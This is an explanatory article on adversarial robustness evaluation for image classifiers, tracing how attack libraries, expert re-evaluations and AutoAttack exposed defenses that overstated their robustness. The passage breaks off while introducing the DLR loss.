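# Did public attack suites curb overclaimed robustness in image classifiers?

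## How robustness is measured and why claims run too high

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Researchers have known since 2013 that someone can make these networks misclassify an image by changing it very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The changed image is called an adversarial example. Many papers propose defenses, which are ways of training or running a classifier so that it resists such changes, and they usually report a percentage for how well the defense works. Very often that percentage was too high. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defenses soon turned out to be wrong.

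From 2016 on, researchers published attack code that anyone could run against a defense. The first releases were libraries, such as CleverHans and Foolbox, from which users picked and tuned attacks. AutoAttack and RobustBench followed in 2020. AutoAttack is a fixed suite of attacks that runs the same way on every model, and RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses it. Whether these tools reduced overclaiming depends partly on what counts as an overclaim, which depends on how researchers measure robustness.

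### Threat models and robust accuracy

No classifier can resist every change, since an unrestricted attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute.

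A standard threat model uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Papers write this limit as 8/255 because most software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. The largest change to any single value is called the ℓ∞ norm of the change, and the images the attacker can reach form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around the original.

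Real attackers do not follow such a rule, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this model of attack is highly limited. They defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The limit is also small enough that the picture's true class should not change, so any change in the classifier's answer is a mistake.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, it is

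$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 8/255 \,\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise.

### Why the exact number is out of reach

Nobody can check the "for every" condition by trying every allowed image. Even if the attacker changes values only in whole steps, each of the 3,072 numbers has up to 17 possible settings, so the count of allowed images has nearly 3,800 digits.

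Better verification methods help only to a limited extent. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks made of ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Splitting each unit into these two cases allows an exact analysis, but $n$ units then give up to $2^n$ sub-problems. They proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Their tool avoided most of the splitting in practice and handled networks of 300 units, which are far smaller than the usual CIFAR-10 classifier.

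Approximating the answer is also hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves this for a related threat model, which limits the sum of the changes. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest adversarial change to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) examined mathematically whether the hard cases depend on contrived weights, by adding random noise to every weight. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, every exact verifier is still inefficient for some starting networks, on average over the noise. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

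Some researchers instead prove, for each image, that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer. The share of test images with such a proof, called certified accuracy, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. But the networks that do best against actual attacks are generally difficult to certify, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the leaderboard, left certificates out because the lower bounds are often well below the true robust accuracy. For most defenses, then, the reported robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when attacked.

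### An attack can only err in one direction

Suppose an evaluator runs an attack on every test image. If the attack finds even one adversarial example for an image, the classifier is not robust on that image. If it finds none, none may exist, or the attack may have missed one, but the evaluator counts the image as robust either way. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weaker attack makes the defense look better.

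Accuracy on a random sample of unaltered images may come out a little high or a little low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and adding test images doesn't correct the error. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) stated formally that the risk measured with a particular attack is biased downwards from the true risk. They called the gap the model's obscurity to that attack. PixelDefend, a defense that cleans up each image before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they evaluated it with the original method, but less than 10% when they used a stronger attack.

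### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It uses the loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on the correct class, and the gradient of the loss, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The attack runs as follows.

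1. Start from a random point inside the allowed region around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the allowed region (the projection).
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds, and see whether the classifier now gets the image wrong.

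In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

In the earlier example, the random start might move the red value from 100 to 105. With a step size of 2, if the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, and the combined effect changes the classifier's answer.

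Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made this way and then attacked it by several methods, always with a limit of 8. The network is the same in every row:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a normally trained copy of the network | 86.0% |
| One large gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

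An author who ran only the one-step attack would have reported robust accuracy ten points higher than one who ran 20 steps of PGD, without misreporting anything.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They had restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. The inference was reasonable for the ordinary networks they examined, trained with or without adversarial examples, but the evidence was much weaker for defenses that interfere with the gradient.

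### Gradient masking

Suppose a defense rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying. The values 100 and 102 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect, the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. The measured robust accuracy is therefore high. But 105 becomes 112, so changing 100 to 105, an allowed change of 5, changes the network's input by 16. The adversarial examples still exist, but PGD can't find them, a problem called gradient masking.

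Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, classified the ways a defense's design can mask gradients. Some operations, such as rounding, destroy the gradient or make it wrong. Random transformations at test time mean that the gradient for one random draw may not fit the next. Long loops of repeated computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. Sometimes the masking is deliberate. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero in order to spoil the gradient. Often the masking is accidental. For example, a network trained against a weak one-step attack can learn gradients that point in directions that don't help the attacker, instead of becoming robust.

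A robustness claim is suspect if attacks with many steps don't beat attacks with one, if a larger allowance doesn't help the attacker, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could move each value by 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1. That result is impossible, because an attacker with an allowance of just 0.5 can already turn every image into the same plain grey square.

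### What the attacker knows

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning it uses the model's internals and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or not even those if the attacker prepares the images on a substitute network. The second row of the table above shows a substitute-network attack, which barely lowered the network's accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing on the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

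Black-box attacks are still useful for catching gradient masking. Uesato and colleagues used one that estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its values at pairs of points on either side of the current image. Because the points lie some distance apart, the comparison can detect a jump in the loss that the gradient at a single point does not show. A white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well, so when a black-box attack does better, something is probably wrong with the gradient.

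An attacker designs an adaptive attack for one particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. Against the rounding defense, the attacker can run the image through the rounding step as usual but compute the gradient as if that step were absent. Rounded and unrounded images are nearly the same, so the substitute gradient is roughly right, and PGD works again. Athalye and colleagues introduced a general version of this method. For a randomized defense, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

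Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks very limited in use, because the default settings of every existing attack were tuned on earlier defenses. This view is hard to reconcile with a standard suite, which runs the same attacks on every model. Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Counting by image

A suite can give a more accurate robustness figure simply by combining its attacks' results image by image. Suppose a classifier labels five unaltered test images correctly. Attack A breaks images 1 and 2, and attack B breaks images 2 and 3. Each attack on its own leaves 60%, so a paper that listed the two results side by side would suggest a robust accuracy of 60%. But the classifier is robust on an image only if no allowed change fools it. Only images 4 and 5 survive both attacks, so the right figure is 40%. Carlini and colleagues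 ask evaluators to report this per-image worst case. Adding an attack can never raise the figure, and lowers it only if the new attack breaks images that the others missed. Two near-copies of PGD will mostly break the same images.

### Overclaims, and what it would mean to curb them

The person who invents a defense usually also chooses the attacks used to test it. Carlini and colleagues observe that after months of work on a defense, it is easy to take a failed attack as a success of the defense, when often the attack failed because the evaluator made a correctable mistake in applying it. The inventor also has the harder task, because they must show that no attack can work, while a critic needs only one that does. If journals and conferences favour high robustness figures, they will favour defenses on which the attacks happened to fail, which presumably inflates published claims further.

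Since the true robust accuracy is unknown, the size of an overclaim has to come from the best evidence to date. The best known robust accuracy of a model is the lowest value that any evaluation has found so far within the stated threat model, and

$$\text{overclaimed robustness} = \text{reported robust accuracy} - \text{best known robust accuracy}.$$

If a paper had tested the five-image classifier with attack A alone and reported 60%, and a critic later added attack B, the overclaim would be 20 percentage points. This measure gives only a lower bound on the true overclaim, because a better attack may lower the best known value further. It also depends on someone re-testing the defense. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-evaluated old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. A defense with no recorded overclaim may be sound, or nobody may have attacked it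 yet, which is a particular problem when comparing recent papers with old ones.

The claim that public attack suites curbed overclaiming could mean three things. The numbers in papers may have moved closer to the best known values, authors may have started running stronger attacks in their own papers, or other people may have started correcting inflated numbers sooner, since running a ready-made suite on a released model is far less work than designing an attack for it. One of these changes can happen without the others. A leaderboard can list a corrected figure soon after publication while the figure in the paper stays inflated, and an author can run an entire suite faithfully and still overclaim if the defense masks its gradients in a way that none of the suite's attacks gets around.

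## Attack libraries and expert re-evaluations before 2020

A programming mistake in an attack usually weakens it and so inflates the defense's score. Researchers released CleverHans, a free library of attack code, in 2016 partly to address this. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) argued that scores from different papers were not comparable without shared code, because a good score may come from a robust model or from a weak implementation of the attack.

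### What the libraries supplied

CleverHans contained reference implementations, versions of each attack that other researchers can treat as correct. The 2018 edition of the CleverHans report describes eleven attacks, ranging from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large gradient step, to PGD and the black-box attack that Uesato and colleagues used. All of them share one interface, so a user who has wrapped a model once can run any attack on it.

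Papernot and colleagues also said that researchers should report the library version, the attacks they ran and the value of every setting. Fixing a bug in an attack can change a score, so the developers raised the first part of the version number whenever a fix did this. They told researchers to compare only scores from versions with the same first part.

They gave a sample sentence for reporting a result, in which a model keeps 97.9% accuracy against FGSM. It includes the version, the attack and the size of the allowed change, so it follows all the reporting rules, but FGSM is the only attack in it. An author who tested the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with only a one-step attack could follow the same rules and still overstate its accuracy under attack by ten percentage points.

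Foolbox followed in 2017. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, complained that the code for most attacks was either unavailable or tied to one software framework, and that two implementations of the same attack often differed in their details. Foolbox worked with six frameworks and offered more than 15 attacks. It also used a different measure of robustness. PGD works within a fixed limit and either succeeds or fails, whereas Foolbox looked for the smallest change that fools the classifier,

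$$\rho(x) = \min_{\delta}\; d(x,\, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that the classifier gets } x+\delta \text{ wrong,}$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The average of $\rho$ over many images is the model's robustness. This fits easily with the definition of robust accuracy, because a classifier is robust on an image at a limit of 8 exactly when the smallest successful change is larger than 8.

This measure can also overstate robustness. Suppose three attacks on one image find successful changes of size 12, 9 and 7. The best estimate of $\rho$ is 7, so the classifier isn't robust on that image at a limit of 8. Someone who ran only the first two attacks would have counted the image as robust. Rauber and colleagues therefore advised users to run as many attacks as possible and keep the smallest change they found.

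### What was left to the user

Neither library included guidance on which attacks would be enough for a given defense. A CleverHans user who picked PGD still had to set the step size, the number of steps and whether to start from a random point. Carlini and Wagner's attack, also in the library, had five settings. Each attack also came with its own loss, so users had to write new code to test a defense that needed a different one.

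Foolbox tuned some attack settings automatically. Its version of FGSM computes the gradient once and then searches along that direction for the smallest step that changes the classifier's prediction, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size. For attacks with many settings, it tuned only some of them, to save computing time.

The libraries' developers sometimes promised more than a library can deliver. Papernot and colleagues wrote that researchers using CleverHans could be assured that high accuracy corresponds to a robust model. In his published lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) told readers who benchmarked with CleverHans that they could be "sure that your model is robust to the best known attacks". Earlier in the lecture, he had noted that many defenses seem to withstand several adaptive attacks and then break. A library can guarantee at most that it implements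 an attack such as PGD correctly, and even a correct PGD is weak if it takes only ten small steps or the gradient is useless.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Experts meanwhile began to break published defenses. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten defenses that try to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. The ten came from the first seven papers to propose such defenses.

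They tested each detector against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The weakest attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and simply attacks the classifier. The strongest knows everything about the detector, and one in between knows how it works but has no access to the trained version. In each case they used their own attack, which looks for a changed image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x').$$

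The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the classifier gets closer to predicting the wrong class the attacker wants, and the constant $c$ balances the two.

An attacker needs a new loss function $\ell$ to fool a classifier and a detector together. One of the detectors was a second network trained to tell natural images from adversarial ones on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It caught 98% of attacks made without knowledge of it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the two networks into one function with eleven classes, the ten digits and "adversarial", and aimed their usual attack at one of the wrong digits. Any image that the combined function assigns to a wrong digit fools both networks. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier.

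Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their authors believed, even against the unaware attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector, which uses the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, had caught 99% of the examples from FGSM and another simple attack. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of harmless images. Carlini and Wagner had to train this detector themselves and found it very difficult, so some of the drop may be due to their copy. Their informed attack still defeated it completely.

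Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits that turned out to be an artifact of MNIST. Natural MNIST digits have a border of almost perfectly black pixels, which typical attacks alter. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, where images have no such border.

This study shows how much a detector's measured performance depends on the choice of attack. CleverHans eventually included both FGSM and the stronger attack, so an author could choose either one. The study provides little evidence about the libraries' effect, because the detectors had all appeared within about a year, when CleverHans was new.

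### Nine defenses from one conference in 2018

By 2018 it was standard practice to test defenses against iterative attacks such as PGD. Athalye and colleagues observed that newer defenses seemed to withstand these attacks. They selected every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Nine papers remained, including one on a detection method that its authors said they had not intended as a defense.

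Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from a defense's design. Using mainly two techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model in its original paper.

Thermometer encoding is one defense that needs the first of them. It replaces each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it is larger than 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. Raising the value to 0.69 doesn't change any digits, but raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh to 1. As with rounding, the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

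Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) generalizes the method that works against a defense that rounds colour values. A network computes its answer in a forward pass, from the image to the class, and its gradient in a backward pass, from the loss back to the image. The attacker leaves the forward pass unchanged but, in the backward pass, replaces the operation that has no useful gradient with a smooth one that does nearly the same thing. For thermometer encoding, a ramp replaces each sudden jump from 0 to 1.

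Replacing the operation only in the backward pass makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Replacing it in both passes is simpler, but the attack then optimizes against a different network from the one under attack. Athalye and colleagues found that this approach was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

Buckman and colleagues combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack they had built for the encoded values. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the same attack. But the network had learned to resist a weak attack, and BPDA cut its accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The original results already pointed to this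 weakness, because adversarial examples borrowed from another network cut accuracy to 67%, and a white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much.

The other technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), comes from earlier work and is the averaging method for defenses that use randomness. One ImageNet defense resized each photograph to a random size and padded it with zeros at random. In EOT the attacker averages the gradient over $k$ random draws $t_1, \dots, t_k$ of the transformation,

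$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)),$$

and takes each step in the averaged direction, which leads to images that fool the classifier whatever the draw. The defense's inventors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

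The table lists the five defenses for which they reported both the claimed accuracy and their own measurement. The rows can't be compared with one another because their datasets and limits differ.

| Defense | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the photograph from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
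| PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

The last row shows one of the two defenses whose claims held. It is a variant of adversarial training that its inventors had already tested with a strong iterative attack, which is probably why their claim was modest. The other was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy under the new attacks, no lower than the 45.8% they had reported.

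Better use of the libraries would not have prevented most of these overclaims. The eleven attacks in the 2018 edition of the CleverHans report include neither BPDA nor EOT. Foolbox came closer, since a later version let users combine one model's predictions with another model's gradient, which is essentially BPDA. But users had to realise that a defense needed this technique and supply the second model themselves.

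Two of the four inventors of thermometer encoding, Ian Goodfellow and Aurko Roy, also co-wrote the CleverHans report. The team therefore knew the library well, and it had built a special attack for its own defense, but it still reported a robustness figure 50 points too high.

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

After 2018, BPDA and EOT were well known and Athalye and colleagues had released their code, so authors could no longer say that they lacked the right tools. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had included some adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses using only techniques already in the literature, and concluded that the problem was method rather than missing tools.

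The researchers who re-evaluated defenses from thirteen papers chose ones that had passed peer review and that each illustrated a distinct idea. If two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defense they had initially selected, including any that held up. They had expected one to hold, a set of adversarially trained detectors whose inventors seemed to have done everything right, but an attack with a better loss function cut its robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. They offered their results to all thirteen teams, and all but one, which did not answer the first message, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

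#### Ensemble diversity

This defense combines several networks and trains them to disagree about which wrong classes are likely, so an image that fools one network should be less likely to fool the others. Its inventors reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a third of the usual limit of 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason in the training method to expect gradient masking, and the original paper reported results for many attacks. But three of these were close relatives of PGD, and the inventors had run all three for only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit. An attack that starts from the original image and never changes direction reaches the edge of the allowed region only at its tenth step. One that starts from a random point farther from that edge doesn't reach it. This may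 explain why, as Tramèr and colleagues noticed, PGD tended to do worse with a random start than without one.

They changed the settings one after another:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

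The other kind of attack starts from an image far from the original that the classifier already gets wrong, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It wasn't yet available when the defense first appeared, so the defense's inventors can't be blamed for leaving it out. But PGD alone had already removed 41 of the 48 points, with changes only to the step size, the number of steps and the number of attempts.

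#### Error-correcting codes

This defense gives each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trains a separate network to predict each digit. If "cat" is 0110 and the networks output something close to 0111, the nearest codeword may still be "cat". An attacker should therefore have to fool several networks at once. The defense's inventors reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255.

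They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image plain grey. They took the fall in accuracy at larger limits as evidence that their defense did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because accuracy should have reached zero at 0.5, and looked for the fault in the code.

A function squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1. The program then took a logarithm, turned the results into class probabilities and took another logarithm to compute the loss. These steps are mathematically harmless, but on a computer with limited precision they are numerically very unstable, which made the gradients unreliable in a way that the defense's designers had not intended.

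Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm and used a loss that compares the class scores directly, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, and accepted any adversarial example found along the way. These 45 runs of 100 steps per image reduced accuracy to below 5%.

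#### Old attacks on new defenses

Several of the thirteen papers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense but did not quite fit the new one. ME-Net, for example, drops random pixels from an image and reconstructs it. The ME-Net paper tested the defense with BPDA but did not average over the random choice of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the adversarially trained version's 50% accuracy under attack, then averaged the gradient over 40 draws, which reduced it to 32%. The same network with adversarial training alone kept more than 40%.

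In another case, the defense's inventors wrote their own PGD instead of using CleverHans or Foolbox. Standard PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so every step has the same size. Their version used the gradient itself, which can be 100,000 times smaller when a classifier is very confident, so each step barely changes the image. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and 32% with another. This gap was so unusual that Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code. The inventors told them that they had left the sign out on purpose.

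### Two attempts at a common test

Instead of relying on researchers to test their own defenses well, someone else could put many defenses through the same tests. Ling and colleagues tried this with DEEPSEC, a platform they presented in 2019 at IEEE S&P, a major security conference. They re-implemented many attacks and defenses and ran the attacks against the defenses. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that the results were misleading and that nobody should use the platform until all its implementations had been checked.

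Carlini's main objection was that DEEPSEC ranked defenses by their average accuracy over all the attacks. Suppose three attacks leave one defense with 90%, 90% and 0% accuracy, and another with 50%, 50% and 45%. The average favours the first defense, 60% to 48%, but a real attacker would use the third attack, which reduces the first defense's accuracy to zero. Carlini found this kind of reversal in the published ranking. The defense with the best average on CIFAR-10 was a weak form of adversarial training, which actual attacks had shown to be less robust than that of Mądry and colleagues.

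DEEPSEC's attacks were also weaker than they should have been. DEEPSEC generated adversarial examples on an undefended network and replayed them against each defense, although the evaluation was supposed to be white-box. Carlini's own version of FGSM succeeded 66% of the time on a DEEPSEC model, compared with the 30.4% that Ling and colleagues had published. He checked four attacks and one defense from DEEPSEC and found a serious flaw in each. CleverHans already contained correct versions of all of them. In one of DEEPSEC's tables, attackers who could change each value by 0.6 succeeded less often than attackers limited to 0.2, which cannot happen when an attack is working properly.

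RobustML, which its maintainers called a community-run reference for defenses against adversarial examples, relied on volunteers to attack the defenses it listed. The maintainers supplied a standard way to state a defense's threat model in code, so that anyone attacking it would know exactly what it claimed. But few researchers were re-testing old defenses, so a defense listed without a successful attack was not necessarily sound.

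### How far this counts against the libraries

Papers accepted at leading conferences continued to greatly overclaim robustness for years after CleverHans and Foolbox came out, which shows that the libraries alone did not prevent overclaiming. The evidence from 2020 is stronger than the evidence from 2018 because by then the necessary techniques were public and authors mostly needed to use them well.

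It is much harder to say whether the libraries reduced overclaiming at all. Without them, more authors might have written their own faulty PGD attacks, and the average overclaim might have been larger. None of the three re-evaluations compares papers that used a library with papers that didn't, and none gives a failure rate for the field. Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses to illustrate different ideas, so their result of thirteen out of thirteen doesn't estimate how often defenses fail in general. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest detectors, which were probably not the best.

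Athalye and colleagues come closest to measuring a failure rate, because they examined every defense of a certain kind from one conference. Seven of the nine failed. Even if these papers were a random sample of all such papers, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The sample was not random, because reviewers had accepted the papers, perhaps partly for their high figures.

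These corrections also depended on very few people. Carlini was an author of all three re-evaluations, the DEEPSEC critique and CleverHans. A defense that he and his co-authors had no time to examine could keep its published figure indefinitely. Some of their work required expert judgment, such as reading the code of the error-correcting defense and finding the unstable logarithms. But most of the drop for ensemble diversity came from using more and larger steps and repeating the attack a few times, settings that someone could choose once for everyone.

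## AutoAttack and its re-evaluation of published defenses

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, so anyone testing a defense with it has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein thought written advice had not worked well enough, because some papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues still evaluated their defenses poorly. When they ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, nearly every model was less robust than its paper claimed.

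### Two faults in PGD

Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss.

To test how much the step size matters, they ran PGD on each model with several step sizes, always using 100 steps and five restarts. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a step of a quarter of the perturbation limit left 44.8% accuracy, and a step of twice the limit left 46.5%. On a defense called feature scattering, the larger step was more effective, leaving 57.3% accuracy compared with 66.8% for the smaller one. Using the first network's better step size on the second would therefore have overstated its accuracy under attack by more than nine points.

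Running PGD for longer doesn't solve this. With a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps. Very small steps keep it rising but don't give better final results. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength, though papers often cite it as evidence.

The other fault is in the cross-entropy loss, which PGD normally uses. A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. To compute the loss, it converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and its gradient is

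$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Suppose three classes have logits 8, 5 and 2, and the first is correct. Their probabilities are about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. The factors in the formula, 0.047 and 0.002, are small, but PGD can still take full steps because it uses only the sign of the total.

Multiplying every logit by 100 gives 800, 500 and 200. The classifier's answers don't change, because the highest logit is still the highest. But the probability of the second class is now about $e^{-300}$, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers these programs normally use, so the computer stores the probabilities as 1, 0 and 0. Both factors become zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves.

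Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defense. PGD worked much better when they divided the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions. The model classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. Their improved version of PGD, using the cross-entropy loss, reduced this accuracy only to 79.7%, while the full AutoAttack suite reduced it to 40.2%.

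### Auto-PGD

Their improved version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size while it runs. It works as follows.

1. Set the step size to twice the perturbation limit. With a limit of 8, the step is 16, which is enough to take a red value from the bottom of its allowed range to the top.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step to a trial point. Then move three quarters of the way there, and add a quarter of the previous move (this addition is called momentum).
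3. Keep a record of the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size. Halve it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since then.
5. After halving, go back to the image with the highest loss and continue from there.

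With $\eta$ for the step size, $u$ for the trial point and $\Pi$ for the projection back into the allowed region, step 2 is

$$u = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big),$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(u-x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\big).$$

For example, suppose a red value has just moved from 104 to 106, the step size is 4 and the gradient now points downwards. The trial value is 102, a move of −4. The attack adds three quarters of that move (−3) and a quarter of the previous move (+0.5) to 106, so the new value is 103.5. The momentum limits how much the attack swings back and forth while the steps are large.

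The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later gap is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%:

$$p_0 = 0,\quad p_1 = 0.22,\quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06\}.$$

For 100 steps, the gaps between checkpoints are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At step 41, for example, Auto-PGD halves the step size if 14 or fewer of the last 19 steps raised the loss. If it halves at every checkpoint, the step size ends up at one sixteenth of a colour value. The attack starts with a long search across the whole allowed region and finishes by refining the best image found so far. With 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint comes at step 220, so more steps also mean a longer initial search. The number of steps is the only setting left to choose, and AutoAttack fixes it at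 100.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, all with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD beat all six on 32 of the models. The best single version of PGD left the models with an average accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 54.0% for Auto-PGD. The average gain over a well-chosen fixed step is therefore under one point, but Auto-PGD doesn't require anyone to find that step. Auto-PGD sometimes does worse than PGD. Against feature scattering, it left accuracy at 62.0%, almost five points higher than PGD with the largest step did. Croce and Hein suspect that defenses like this one distort the loss so much that large, nearly random steps work better than careful gradient ascent.

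### A loss that ignores scale

Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss,

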